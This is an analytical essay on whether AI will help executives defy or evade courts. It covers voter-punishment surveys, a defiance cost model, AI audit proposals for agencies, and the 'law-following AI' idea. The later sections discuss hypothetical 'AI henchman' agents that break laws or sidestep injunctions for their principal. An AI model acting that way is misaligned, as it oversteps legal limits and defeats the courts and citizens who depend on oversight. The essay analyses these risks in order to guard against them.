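The other example is a much duller 1992 ruling on party funding. The court annulled a fixed payment to every party that won at least 2 percent of the vote. Parliament's replacement in 1994 paid one mark per vote, plus a bonus of 0.30 marks for each of a party's first five million votes. Any party with more than five million votes therefore got the same extra 1.5 million marks, which is in effect a fixed payment. Few voters were likely to work this out, but constitutional lawyers noticed. The federal president took an unusually long time to sign the law, but he signed it.

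In an earlier article, Vanberg defined a transparent environment as one in which evasion "will become public knowledge and will result in a public backlash". Engst, Grundmanns and Gschwend (2021), who quote this definition, object that it treats transparency as something a country either has or lacks. The definition also combines public knowledge with backlash, though AI might make evasion much easier to spot without making anyone angrier about it.

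Vanberg found that judges think strategically too, and that public opinion and transparency affect how they rule. If AI made defiance easier, judges might therefore become more cautious first, without any rise in defiance. In the Marquette Law School Poll's *Do Americans believe the president must obey a Supreme Court ruling?* (2025), 55 percent of 1,043 American adults thought the Court was already going out of its way to avoid rulings Donald Trump might refuse to obey. This is evidence only of what the public believes, since the justices don't say which rulings they avoid.

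### Does law restrain presidents at all?

The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule go further in *The Executive Unbound* (2011), arguing that law does little to restrain a modern president. Congress passes broad statutes because it can't foresee every problem, crises move faster than legislators and judges do, and judges defer to officials who know more than they do. Posner and Vermeule still think fears of dictatorship in the United States are overblown, because elections and public opinion restrain presidents. Presidents also need people's trust to get much done, so they sometimes limit their own freedom to act, for instance by appointing members of the other party, to show that they mean what they say.

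*Concentration of Power in the Executive* (Koh 2025) describes a similar growth in presidential power, mainly in foreign affairs, but explains it differently. Harold Koh, a former State Department legal adviser, thinks Trump could not have evaded the law in his first term if the other branches had done their jobs. He blames government lawyers, a Republican Congress and a compliant Supreme Court. In his view, better lawyers and bolder judges could restore legal limits on the president. Posner and Vermeule would expect them to fail without public support.

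Brookings' *Is the growth of executive power a threat to constitutional democracy?* (2025) warns that if most people came to see courts as illegitimate whenever they ruled against public opinion, a president could defy the Supreme Court "and get away with it".

### The decision in numbers

Suppose a leader would gain 10 units of value from defying a court order, but would lose 20 if people noticed and punished the defiance. If the chance of punishment is 60 percent, the expected loss is 0.6 × 20 = 12, which exceeds the gain, so the leader complies. At 40 percent, the expected loss is only 8, so the leader defies the court. The leader's choice changes at 50 percent, which is the gain divided by the loss.

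Defying a court hurts a leader only if people notice and enough of them then act. An 80 percent chance that they notice, multiplied by a 75 percent chance that enough of them then act, gives the 60 percent in the example. AI could change either probability, as well as the leader's gain and loss.

| What AI might do | What changes | Effect on the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Replace officials who might leak | People notice less often | Defiance is more attractive |
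| Produce propaganda for each voter | People who notice act less often | Defiance is more attractive |
| Help opponents and reporters search records | People notice more often | Compliance is more attractive |
| Do the work of officials, workers and soldiers | Punishment costs the leader less | Defiance is more attractive |
| Carry out the forbidden policy more fully | The leader gains more | Defiance is more attractive |

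Fairly small changes can be enough to alter a leader's decision. If fewer leaks cut the chance that defiance is noticed from 80 to 60 percent, the chance of punishment falls to 45 percent and the expected loss to 9, so the leader defies. If opponents then use their own AI to raise the chance of notice to 70 percent, the expected loss rises to 10.5 and the leader complies again. But if a leader's chance of punishment fell from 90 to 70 percent, the expected loss would still be 14 and the leader would still comply. AI could therefore reduce the expected political loss from defiance for years with no visible effect, until it neared the level at which a leader would defy.

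The example so far gives the leader only two choices, but real leaders can also claim to comply while doing something else. Suppose this brings a gain of only 6, but the chance of punishment is 20 percent because few people can tell what happened. The expected loss is 4, so the leader comes out 2 ahead. Open defiance, with a 60 percent chance of punishment, leaves the same leader 2 behind. Evasion is therefore the leader's best choice, and AI that made it harder to detect would help such a leader more than AI that could win an open fight with the courts.

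The numbers are invented. Leaders don't know the real ones either, so they act on a guess about how the public will react, and they might be badly wrong. The calculation still shows what evidence would help. The easiest part of it to study is whether voters punish a leader who ignores a court.

### What voters do when a leader ignores a court

Large majorities of Americans tell pollsters that presidents must obey the courts. In May 2025, the Marquette Law School Poll (2025) found that 79 percent said so about federal courts, and in Marquette's September 2025 survey 84 percent said so about the Supreme Court. States United's *Americans Continue to Agree* (2026) reports that Republicans in a May 2026 survey strongly agreed that Trump should respect court rulings.

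Fewer people say they would vote against an official for defying a court. *A slim majority of Americans would not vote for officials defying the Supreme Court* (Verasight, 2026) surveyed 1,000 adults about an official seeking re-election who had refused to follow a Supreme Court decision. Fifty-five percent said they were unlikely to vote for that person, 9 percent said they were likely to, and the rest were neutral or unsure. A president in a second term can't run again, so those votes would hurt only the president's party.

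Some partisans support defying courts outright. In May 2025, according to the Polarization Research Lab's *Partisan Animosity and America*, 18 percent of Republicans and 10 percent of Democrats supported ignoring rulings by the other party's judges. Among Republicans who identified with Trump's MAGA movement, support had peaked at 30 percent the month before.

Survey experiments are better evidence than polls because researchers give randomly chosen groups different versions of a story and compare their reactions. Amanda Driscoll, Jay Krehbiel and Michael Nelson ran the most direct test for their 2025 book, *The Efficacy of Judicial Review*, which they discussed with Grossmann (2025) in *Can judicial review stop a lawless executive?* In 2021, they told people in the United States, Germany, Poland and Hungary about a pandemic policy. They told some that a court had upheld the policy and others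 that a court had struck it down, and then said that the executive had gone ahead with it.

In the United States and Germany, people accepted the policy less when the executive had overridden a court. Nelson called the effect small to moderate, and it was absent among Americans who cared least about the rule of law. In Poland and Hungary, whose governments had already weakened the courts, four experiments found no effect, even among people who cared most about the rule of law. The public seems to punish defiance only where it thinks the court is independent. A leader who has captured a court can therefore ignore its occasional adverse rulings with little public backlash. But capture has a limit, because a court's approval did not make people more willing to accept a policy in any of the four countries.

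The result held whichever party the executive in the story belonged to. But Nelson told Grossmann that Trump loses no support among Democrats by ignoring a court, because they already oppose what he is doing. Only Republicans have support to withdraw, and not many of them object. This is Weingast's bystander problem again, with the president's own voters as the group that has to join in opposing him.

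Krehbiel saw one reason for hope, which is that Republicans may find it harder to dismiss a Supreme Court that includes several of Trump's own appointees than a district judge whom the news calls a Biden appointee. In July 2026, 74 percent of Republicans and only 22 percent of Democrats approved of the Court's work, according to the Marquette Law School Poll (2026). The Court is most popular with the people whose anger would hurt this president politically, but no one knows whether it would stay popular with them after a direct clash with him.

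Other experiments are less reassuring. Montgomery, Rogol and Fleming (2024), in *Executives Strike Back*, found that partisans reward a candidate who ignores a Supreme Court decision that hurt their party, so with those voters defiance becomes a gain in the politician's calculation instead of a loss. Driscoll and Nelson, in *The Costs of Court Curbing*, tested reactions to attacks on courts rather than to defiance of a ruling. They found some punishment, mostly from people who thought highly of the court, and less when the attacker belonged to the respondent's own party.

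*Democracy in America?* (2020), by Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik, measures how much voters punish undemocratic candidates. About 1,700 Americans chose between invented candidates, some of whom held undemocratic positions, such as ignoring rulings by the other party's judges. Candidates with such a position lost about 11.7 percent of the vote on average, but only about 3.5 percent when the candidates' parties and policies resembled those in real elections. The smaller loss is enough to defeat a politician in a close race, but not one in a safe seat.

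Some voters may even punish the people defending the courts. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025) describes people who dislike the fight over a packed court more than the packing itself, and who blame the opposition for starting it. In the paper's model, this lets norm-breakers persist even where defenders would beat them in a direct contest. European voters seem somewhat more protective of their courts. Engst and Gschwend found that even government supporters in several European countries tended to reject reforms that would weaken the courts to their own side's benefit.

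All these experiments probably overstate the punishment, because participants read a single story in which a leader plainly did something wrong. Nelson admitted that even he and his co-authors, who follow court rulings for a living, couldn't keep up with the district court decisions of early 2025. More publicity may not help either. Carlin, Castrellón and colleagues suggest in *Public Reactions to Noncompliance with Judicial Orders* that people who learn how often officials disobey courts may come to accept it.

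On this evidence, a 75 percent chance that voters punish defiance they notice seems too high, at least in the United States. If so, voters can't be the main reason American officials usually obey. Grossmann suggested to his guests that relations among insiders mattered more, and gave the example of Justice Department lawyers who don't want to tell a judge that the government is disobeying. In the same conversation, Krehbiel said that insiders also consider public opinion, and that leaders may avoid blatant defiance because they expect to be punished for it. If he is right, the fear of punishment restrains leaders more than the punishment itself would, and a leader who defied a major ruling and got away with it would do lasting damage to the courts.

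### How long institutions have to adapt

Even if AI makes it easier for executives to defy courts, that may take a long time. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly. But they argue that society will change only as fast as people and organizations do, and that regulation, professional norms, inertia and political resistance all slow that change. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI's spread in safety-critical work lags decades behind its invention.

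They also see a widening gap between AI's results on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. In their tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote. By the same logic, AI might take over benefit calculations well before it could run a ministry or hold a political coalition together.

Kapoor and colleagues don't discuss court orders, but their argument fairly clearly implies that if a government needs ten years to hand most of its work to AI, there will be several elections and many lawsuits before any leader can do without officials. Legislators could use that time to decide what government AI may do and who gets to inspect it. Kapoor and colleagues value delay for this reason, but they think institutions need serious reform to continue keeping society stable. The delay would not help the courts if nobody used it to make reforms.

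The argument is weaker for an executive that wants to move fast, because the executive controls many of the things that slow adoption. It writes the rules on government software and can dismiss managers who object. DOGE employees sorted humanities grants with ChatGPT without waiting for the agency to modernize. A leader also needs AI only in the few offices that matter to a particular dispute. Courts and legislatures are organizations too, so whatever slows the executive's use of AI is likely to slow theirs.

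Slow adoption could also mean that the chance of punishment falls years before its severity does. Propaganda and the screening of officials need little more than a language model and willing staff, while replacing soldiers needs robots, factories and a defence ministry that trusts the robots.

### The leader who needs fewer people

The hardest objection to the political view is that the punishment, the 20 in the example, could shrink. A leader fears the public's anger partly because angry people can stop doing things the leader needs, so a leader who needs fewer people has less reason to fear their anger.

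Suppose 12 of the 20 comes from lost votes and allies, and the other 8 from officials who resign, workers who strike and soldiers who stay in their barracks. If AI can do all of those people's jobs, the loss falls to 12, and the leader complies only when the chance of punishment is above 83 percent. If the loss falls by another 2, perhaps because of an unfair election, it only equals the gain. Below that point, defiance benefits the leader even if reporters prove every act of it and voters punish every one.

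Defenders of the political view can answer that elections don't depend on how useful voters are. People who lose their jobs to machines can still vote, and a leader who loses an honest election loses the powers of office, including control of the AI workforce. As long as elections stay honest and close, most of the 12 is safe.

But this works only if something makes a defeated leader leave. Fearon (2006) argues in *Self-Enforcing Democracy* that elections survive only if the people in power want to hold them and accept the results. In his model, citizens can always rebel, but they unseat a ruler only if enough of them do it together. A ruler with loyal machines in place of soldiers might survive a much larger rebellion, and so might have less reason to hold elections. If so, AI that can replace soldiers threatens elections as well as courts, and the political view offers no separate safeguard.

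A government whose AI could replace only office workers would still need police and soldiers, as well as the companies that build, power and update the software. Those companies employ far fewer people than a civil service does, so a leader could find them easier to buy off or threaten. But any one of them might be able to halt the government's work within hours.

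## The view that AI can make government easier to check

Leaders can break the law more safely when nobody outside the government can tell what their officials did. Nicholas Caputo, who teaches at Johns Hopkins University, thinks AI can make officials' actions harder to hide. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* sets out at length the optimistic view, in which judges, legislators and ordinary people would use AI to understand decisions they now have to take largely on trust.

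### Why judges check the paperwork

Caputo starts with the railways. In the late nineteenth century, neither courts nor state legislatures could work out what a "just and reasonable" freight rate was, so in 1887 Congress created an expert body, the Interstate Commerce Commission. Judges then had to review decisions by experts whose reasoning they couldn't follow. In a 1913 railway case, the Supreme Court told them to leave the commission's conclusions alone and check whether it had enough evidence and had followed fair procedures.

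In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Caputo (2025) calls the problem behind this compromise the capability-accountability trap. A government needs experts to manage complicated technology, but the more expert it becomes, the harder it is for outsiders to tell whether it is acting properly. Caputo explains that a judge who can't say whether a decision was correct can still check that the agency gave reasons and considered the evidence. Justice John Paul Stevens said "When I get so confused, I go with the agency" during the Supreme Court's deliberations over a 1984 pollution case.

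The procedures for checking government have become slow and expensive. The US government recently took three years to change one number, the limit on fine particles in the air. It had to process 700,000 public comments, and it published a 200-page explanation, although the law requires a "concise" one. Agencies write such documents so that their rules will survive lawsuits, and few people without lawyers can use them.

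In Caputo's reading, the Supreme Court has responded by making government simpler. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, voters can blame the president for whatever an agency does. But voters can know who is responsible for a decision without knowing what it was based on. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result in *Slaughter*, wrote separately that "while electoral accountability is a good thing, it cannot be the only thing."

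Caputo would keep the experts and use AI to make their work easier to understand. A judge or a legislator's assistant could ask an AI system which assumptions a cost estimate depends on and get an answer that cites the agency's documents. He expects this to work best for decisions made in large numbers using fixed criteria, such as those on benefits and permits. AI could explain a scientific dispute behind a pollution rule without settling it. When a decision trades one value against another, such as lower emissions against jobs, he wants AI to explain the tradeoff and let people decide.

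### Three proposals and one denied claim

Caputo also proposes three changes to the law on agencies' own use of AI. To see how they fit together, suppose a benefits agency uses an AI system to recommend decisions on 10,000 disability claims a month, and an official signs each decision.

Before relying on the system, the agency would have to compile what Caputo calls a Model and System Dossier, which would become part of the administrative record. It would cover the system's purpose, training data, test results for different groups of people, attempts to make it fail, and the plan for monitoring it. It would also list the officials responsible, how much human reviewers actually do, and every change to the model. In the example, the agency tests the system in January on 5,000 old claims that specialists have decided again. The system wrongly rejects 4 percent of eligible claimants, and an outside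 auditor confirms the figure. In normal use, it rejects 40 percent of all claims.

In March the supplier retrains the system. The rejection rate rises to 49 percent because the new version gives more weight to recent medical records and less to work history. Nobody has changed the eligibility rules, but in practice it has become harder to qualify.

Caputo's second proposal would treat a large enough change to a model as a change of policy. An agency would check whether an update altered outcomes, the factors behind them, the effect on particular groups, or the model's basic design. It would set thresholds for outcomes in advance, perhaps three percentage points in this case. If an update crossed the threshold, the agency would have to revise the dossier, notify the public and explain the expected effect. If the update changed the standard claimants had to meet, the agency would also have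 to go through the legal process for amending a rule. Small updates would need only a log entry.

The agency in the example does none of this. In April it turns down a warehouse worker with a back injury. It sends the worker an individual explanation written by AI, as Caputo proposes, instead of a form letter. The explanation is that the medical evidence doesn't rule out desk work. The worker sues and gets the dossier.

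Under Caputo's third proposal, which he calls deference to audit, the judge would ask whether the agency had tested, monitored and documented its system to a set standard, and whether someone independent had verified this, rather than whether the model was right. If so, the judge would presume that the technical part of the agency's decision was reasonable, though a claimant could still win by finding a specific flaw. In the worker's case, the judge only has to compare dates to see that the agency gets no presumption, because the auditor checked the January version and the March version handled the claim.

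The judge then has to choose a remedy. Annulling every decision since March would cancel approvals as well as rejections and could overwhelm the agency. Caputo would often leave the decisions standing while the agency fixes the problem, though he thinks annulment may be necessary if a system has systematically rejected eligible people. In April the system rejected about 4,900 people, probably 900 more than the January version would have. The judge could order the agency to run the rejected claims through the January version and have officials reconsider each one it would have approved. If a human examiner had become stricter, no court could rerun claims past the examiner's earlier self. Correcting the model would also help every later claimant, while overruling one examiner among thousands changes very little.

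If the agency had retested the March version, published the change and passed a new audit, the worker would have a much harder case. The worker might have to show, for example, that the system misreads records from small clinics. Caputo intends this protection to encourage agencies to invest in audits.

The plan also has to be affordable. If an audit costs $600,000 and the system handles 120,000 claims a year, one audit a year adds $5 to each claim. If the supplier makes a major change every month and each change needs a full audit, auditing adds $60. Caputo accepts that his proposal fails if auditing costs grow as fast as the systems become more complex, because the dossier would then just add another layer of procedure.

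### Speeding up the other branches

O'Keefe and colleagues think AI will by default strengthen the executive, because a government can control data centres and software centrally in a way that it can't control millions of people. The executive also has more tasks to hand to AI, and it can act as one body, while Congress is made up of rivals. If so, courts and legislatures will lose power relative to the executive even if nobody attacks them. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore raise the possibility of "differential acceleration", deliberately speeding up AI in the other branches, especially the courts.

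Caputo describes a system for Congress that would read every major new rule and its supporting documents. It could warn a legislator that an agency had quietly widened a legal definition, or show that a rule's benefits exceed its costs only if the agency puts a high value on each life saved. Congress's research and audit offices could run it. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether AI could also help members negotiate and draft laws quickly when the executive misuses its AI systems. These are still designs and research questions. Caputo also concedes that AI can't make legislators supervise an agency if they would rather avoid the political consequences.

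Judges already use AI, mostly in modest ways. Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026) describes a December 2025 survey of 502 randomly selected federal judges, 112 of whom replied. More than 60 percent of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4 percent did so weekly or daily. Legal research was the most common use, followed by document review. About a fifth of respondents banned AI in their chambers, and 45.5 percent said their court administration offered no training. Judges interested in AI may have been more likely to reply, so the true rates of use could be lower.

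Some judges go further and are trying AI for jury instructions, summaries of a case's history and questions to ask at hearings, according to Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026). Anthony Porcelli, a magistrate judge in Florida, used it during a hearing to research a point that had just come up.

When a judge uses AI in this way, the parties may be unable to challenge what the model says. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), which is about contract disputes, compares a judge who privately asks a model what a contract means to one who commissions a report from an expert whom neither side can cross-examine. It proposes that the judge either tell both sides beforehand which model, version, prompt and settings will be used, or give the task to a neutral expert. A judge who used AI to search an agency's files would have the same reason to disclose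 it, since the agency might be able to show that the model had missed something.

### How accurate the tools are

The best measurement comes from debt collection cases in Los Angeles. When a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit, the court can grant a default judgment, which lets the plaintiff win uncontested. Only 6 percent of defendants in the city's debt cases respond, so court staff are often the only people who check the plaintiff's documents, and they have about four minutes per case. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 such judgments and found that courts make many mistakes without AI. The court should have refused 4 percent of the judgments outright and awarded less money in 10 percent. In 32 percent, the plaintiff should have corrected an error before the court granted the judgment.

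Worledge and colleagues then built a tool with the court's judges and lawyers. For each legal requirement, it finds relevant passages in the plaintiff's filings, recommends an answer and links to the passages so a person can check them. The researchers randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without the tool. Students with the tool were 6.0 percent more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9 percent faster. They were right 88 percent of the time about whether the plaintiff had proved the date of the last payment and sued in time, compared with 78 percent for students without the tool. They caught most of the tool's mistakes but accepted a few on questions that students without it answered correctly.

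Checking an agency's dossier would be similar, since a reviewer would compare documents with a list of requirements. The result is encouraging for that kind of work, especially since the tool used GPT-4.1, which newer models have long since surpassed. The result is weaker evidence about harder legal tasks. Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, cite an October 2026 test in which the best model fully completed only about a quarter of a set of complex legal assignments. Lawyers have also filed briefs that cite cases a chatbot invented.

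It is also unclear how judges will treat advice from AI. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on AI in decisions about pretrial release, sentencing and parole. They found substantial gaps in the evidence on how judges respond to AI advice and how those responses vary between judges. A tool that is accurate in tests could still make rulings worse if judges trusted it in cases where it was wrong.

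### What happens when citizens have the tools

Members of the public have taken up AI faster than courts have. Zhang and colleagues describe how this could bring more grievances before a judge. For someone with a 20 percent chance of winning a $3,000 claim without a lawyer, the claim is worth $600 on average, so it isn't worth pursuing if drafting the papers takes $1,000 worth of effort. It becomes worth pursuing if AI cuts that effort to $400. People might then go to court over small losses that a government could once impose without fear of a lawsuit.

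More people are suing on their own. Shah and Levy (2026) found in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* that the share of federal civil cases with a self-represented party rose from a long-run average of about 11 percent to 16.8 percent in fiscal year 2025. They also ran a detector for AI-generated text on random samples of complaints, including ones that lawyers wrote, and it flagged 1 percent of those from 2023 and 18 percent of those from early 2026. Everyone got access to chatbots at about the same time, so it is hard to tell whether chatbots caused the rise in self-representation. Zhang and colleagues tried to address this by using prisoners, who presumably have less access to AI, as a comparison group. Relative to prisoners' petitions in the same districts, self-representation rose by 6.6 percentage points, or 5.7 after they allowed for earlier trends.

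In Shah and Levy's data, self-represented parties clearly won fewer than 1 percent of the cases that ended within 180 days, both before and after chatbots arrived. Settlements rose slightly, from about 20 to 23 percent, while outright losses fell from 19 to 13 percent. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* interprets the same study more hopefully, as a hint that AI may be helping people get to court without a lawyer and perhaps succeed there.

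*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) reports less encouraging results. Among complaints that self-represented people wrote freely instead of on a court form, judges dismissed 61.1 percent of those with signs of AI drafting and 53.6 percent of the others, even though the first group cited more law and so looked more professional. The difference in dismissal rates doesn't prove that AI harmed anyone's case, because people with weak claims may be more likely to use it.

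For checks on the executive, it matters most whom these people are suing, and so far there is little sign that the boom in AI-assisted lawsuits extends to suits that hold the federal executive to account. The share of plaintiffs without lawyers rose sharply in civil rights cases, some of which are against public officials. But Cohen-Sasson found that the share fell by 2.3 percentage points in Social Security cases and 3.7 points in immigration cases, two fields in which people usually sue the federal government. Shah and Levy also leave out habeas corpus petitions, so their figures don't cover people who use AI to challenge their detention.

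### An executive that doesn't want to be checked

The warehouse worker won because the agency kept an accurate log. In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) agree with Caputo that AI can make a bureaucracy more transparent, but they point out that digital systems don't automatically produce the records that accountability needs or protect them from alteration. The people who design and buy a system decide whether it does. Schmitz and Bryson add that officials who believe AI is bound to be opaque may end up buying opaque systems.

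Under Caputo's scheme, an agency that kept poor records would lose the presumption in its favour. If a supplier claimed that its model was a trade secret, the judge and the claimant's experts could examine it in confidence. These are good answers for disability benefits, but they are much weaker for surveillance or military operations, where the government can classify the records and the people affected may never learn that they have a claim. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether an AI system could audit classified systems and report violations without revealing secrets. Even if it could, judges would need to know that the executive hadn't tampered with the auditor.

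Human auditors raise the same worry. Caputo suggests units inside each agency, inspectors general, a standards centre in the Commerce Department and a central review office, possibly in the White House budget office. All of these are in the executive branch, and after *Slaughter* Congress has much less power to protect their leaders from dismissal. The Government Accountability Office, which Caputo also suggests, works for Congress and looks like the safest choice, though he notes it would need more technical staff. Deference to audits could even help a determined president, since a friendly auditor's certificate would make a bad system harder to challenge.

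The executive may also have better AI than the people checking it. Caputo's discussion of unequal tools is about well-funded private groups, which he thinks may gain less from AI than ordinary people do because they already have plenty of expert help. That doesn't address the government's advantage, but he also argues that checking an answer generally takes less work than producing one, which suggests that a judge may not need a model as good as the agency's. This argument is convincing when the judge needs to confirm that a cited document exists and supports the agency's claim. It is less convincing when the judge needs to notice that the agency left a document out, because a model can't check a file it has never received.

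An agency could also use AI to produce any number of plausible reasons for what it had already decided to do. US law requires agencies to give their real reasons, but judges have always struggled to tell these from invented ones. Caputo proposes that courts test an explanation against the system's behaviour in similar cases. If the agency says it rejected the worker's claim for lack of medical evidence, an expert can add the missing evidence and run the claim again. If the system still rejects it, the explanation was false or at least incomplete. This is an advantage over human officials, who can't decide the same case twice with a fresh mind. But the expert needs a working copy of the version that made the decision, not just a log entry. The test also shows only what influenced the software's decision. If a minister told the supplier to make the system harsher, a court would still need evidence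 of that from emails and meetings.

Finally, judges may understand what the government did and still allow it. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether courts would still have good reason to defer to the executive's expertise if AI gave them comparable expertise. The Supreme Court had already weakened that reason in 2024, when it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws. But judges also defer because they think national security should be left to the president, or because they fear the president will ignore their orders, and AI that explains documents does not address either reason.

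Understanding what a government has done also doesn't make it obey a court order. The states in the 2025 funding dispute already knew that their money was missing, and they still had to go back to the judge twice. Caputo's proposals would do more for people like the warehouse worker, who otherwise couldn't know that they had lost their benefits because of a software update.

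## The view that government AI should be built to obey the law

Caputo's tools could show a judge that an agency had ignored an order, but someone in the agency would still have to carry out the order. If AI agents do the agency's work, their design determines which orders they follow. On this view, the law should decide in advance which orders those are, and any AI agent that works for a government should refuse an illegal instruction, even from the president.

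*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) named the idea and gave it its fullest defence. The paper calls an agent loyal if it reliably acts for its principal, the person or body that gives it instructions. A loyal agent may be an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when breaking it would do its principal more harm than good, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit. A law-following agent is also loyal, but it won't break the law for its principal.

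An AI henchman would treat an injunction as one more risk to weigh, and O'Keefe and colleagues expect it to look for ways to help its principal without exposing the principal to contempt of court. That risk is small for the US government, because courts almost never punish its officials. Parrillo thinks shame makes these officials obey anyway, but shame would not influence software. A government staffed by henchmen would therefore lose what seems to be the strongest motive for obeying courts and be left with the fear of punishment, which has mattered least.

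A government could end up with AI agents that would break the law for it, even if it never asked for such agents. Developers can't yet reliably make an advanced agent follow any set of rules, including legal ones. Even an agent that did exactly what its principal wanted would break the law if its principal wanted it to.

### Duties without rights

The law now places duties on people and on organizations that act through people. O'Keefe and colleagues would make AI agents "legal actors", their term for entities that owe duties but need not have rights. They acknowledge with discomfort that the historical precedent for duties without rights is slavery, which they reject as a model. They want the duties to be about as broad as those on people, but they give priority to the core of constitutional and criminal law and to basic tort law, which covers wrongful harm to others, and care much less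 about rules such as those on jaywalking.

More than forty scholars discussed the proposal in Cambridge in August 2025, and Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) records objections to it. Some participants thought that duties for software would distract attention from the companies that make it. Others doubted that anyone could fairly judge whether an agent had broken a duty without giving it some procedural rights, such as a right to appeal. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, tests the idea of giving AI duties without full personhood against comparable legal forms, including one in Spain.

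Courts could restrain a government without resolving any of this. A statute could forbid agencies from using AI agents that fail a test of lawful behaviour. The agency would bear the duty, as it does when it runs unsafe vehicles.

### Why start with government

O'Keefe and colleagues are unsure how far private AI should have to follow the law, but they are confident that government AI should be built to obey it. In one of their examples, a prison warden forges a doctor's note to stop a prisoner's medicine, as punishment for disrespecting a guard. The prisoner's lawyer can't respond until the next day, and the prisoner's eyesight suffers permanent damage. The prisoner can sue the warden, and the state will probably pay the damages.

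The prisoner could sue a human official for this, but might have nobody to sue if an AI agent ran the prison and did the same thing. The statute that allows such suits covers only a "person". The medical staff who withheld the medicine were deceived, and some states are immune from suit.

At the Cambridge workshop, participants disagreed about whether lawsuits would keep companies' AI agents within the law. According to Lawfare, few disputed that liability will deter government AI less than it deters government employees. Governments already rely heavily on prevention. They make officials swear oaths, bar most people with serious convictions from the FBI and the armed forces, and require soldiers to disobey some unlawful orders. Law-following AI applies the same approach to software.

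A government could also keep AI agents out of sensitive work. O'Keefe and colleagues don't rule this out, but they note that citizens would miss out on better services, that officials may need trusted AI to supervise private AI, and that rival states might use such agents anyway. The argument about rivals is much stronger for an army than for a benefits office.

### Refusing, reporting and carrying out

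An agent that refuses illegal instructions won't necessarily do what a court orders. The 2025 dispute over frozen federal money shows the difference.

| What the agent does | Effect in the funding dispute | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses illegal instructions | It won't freeze the money | If a person has already frozen it, the money stays frozen |
| Reports violations | It tells Congress or the judge that the money hasn't moved | Someone still has to make the agency pay |
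| Carries out court orders | It releases the money when the order arrives | The government may not get the money back if it wins on appeal |

*Law-Following AI* is mainly about refusal. But refusal would help least with court orders that require an agency to act, which is where Parrillo found compliance worst. O'Keefe and colleagues' 2026 research agenda, *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, raises questions about reporting and automatic compliance, including with congressional subpoenas, but offers no design for either.

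Automatic compliance would need at least three things. The agent would have to confirm that an order was genuine, since a forged one could release money or prisoners. The order would have to be precise. Software could release a named sum to a named state, but it couldn't determine what counts as a clear notice to Medicare recipients. The government would also need time to ask a higher court to suspend the order. In the funding case, the appeals court refused to suspend it eleven days after the first order. An automatic delay of that length would have been hard on programmes that were running out of money, but compliance would still have come sooner than it did.

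### One deportation under three rules

Suppose a government agency uses AI agents to arrange deportation flights, and one flight is due to leave at 6 p.m. At 2 p.m., a district court forbids the government from deporting a man on the passenger list. At 3 p.m., the president's lawyers tell the agency that the order is void because the judge had no power to hear the case. The government has appealed, but no higher court has suspended the order.

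In the United States, the government has to obey an injunction even while appealing it, until a court says otherwise. There is a narrow exception for orders from a court that plainly lacked jurisdiction, and the lawyers are trying to fit their case into it.

If the agent's rule is to obey its principal, it leaves the man on the list, and he is out of the country by night. If the appeals court upholds the order a week later, the judge can tell the government to bring him back, but another country may by then be holding him. The rule has a democratic defence, since district judges do make mistakes and voters can punish a president who wrongly ignores them. But it lets the president choose whether to comply with any injunction. Telling the agent to obey the law as well changes nothing if it must accept the president's lawyers' interpretation of it.

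An agent could be built to **obey the latest binding order**. It would take the man off the list and keep checking the court's records, and if the appeals court suspended the order at 5 p.m., it would put him back. This is closest to what US law already requires of officials. The rule is hard to apply when an order is ambiguous or two courts disagree, and a mistaken ruling would take effect immediately. In this case, ignoring a correct order would be worse than obeying a mistaken one, because the man may end up beyond any court's help instead of spending longer in detention. The reverse can be true when a judge orders a prisoner's release and the prisoner disappears before the government wins its appeal.

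The agent could **halt and refer the case to a human official**. How cautious this is depends on what happens when nobody acts. If the man will be deported unless someone removes his name from the flight list, halting lets the deportation go ahead. If the judge had ordered his release, halting would keep him in a cell, and a legal memo calling the order void would be enough to block compliance. The official might be a political appointee who puts him on the plane, or one of the few staff left, with hundreds of other cases that afternoon. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a suggestion from the *AI 2027* scenario that military AI could stay out of real constitutional crises and leave them to human soldiers. That makes more sense for weapons than for prisons, because with weapons doing nothing is usually the safer mistake.

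A mixture of the three would probably work better than any one alone. The agent would follow the latest binding order, whatever the executive's lawyers said. It would refer the case to a person and notify the court only if the order was unclear or if obeying it would have effects no later ruling could undo. In the meantime, it would do whatever kept the man within the court's reach. Someone would still have to decide which cases met those conditions.

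### Who interprets the law for the agent

O'Keefe and colleagues worry that an agent relying on its own reading of statutes and past cases might reach "radically unorthodox legal conclusions" and act on them, which could destabilize the legal system. They find it more appealing for the agent to predict what a court would decide. Federal judges already do something similar when they have to predict how a state's highest court would rule on state law. But the agent shouldn't count an action as legal just because it could hide the evidence, bribe the judge or persuade the president to grant a pardon.

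Many rules that bind the executive never reach a court, often because nobody has the right to sue, so the agent would have little basis for predicting how a court would rule. In the United States, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel usually interprets these rules for the executive branch, using authority that comes from the president. An agent that accepted the office's opinions would be no more independent of the president than the office is.

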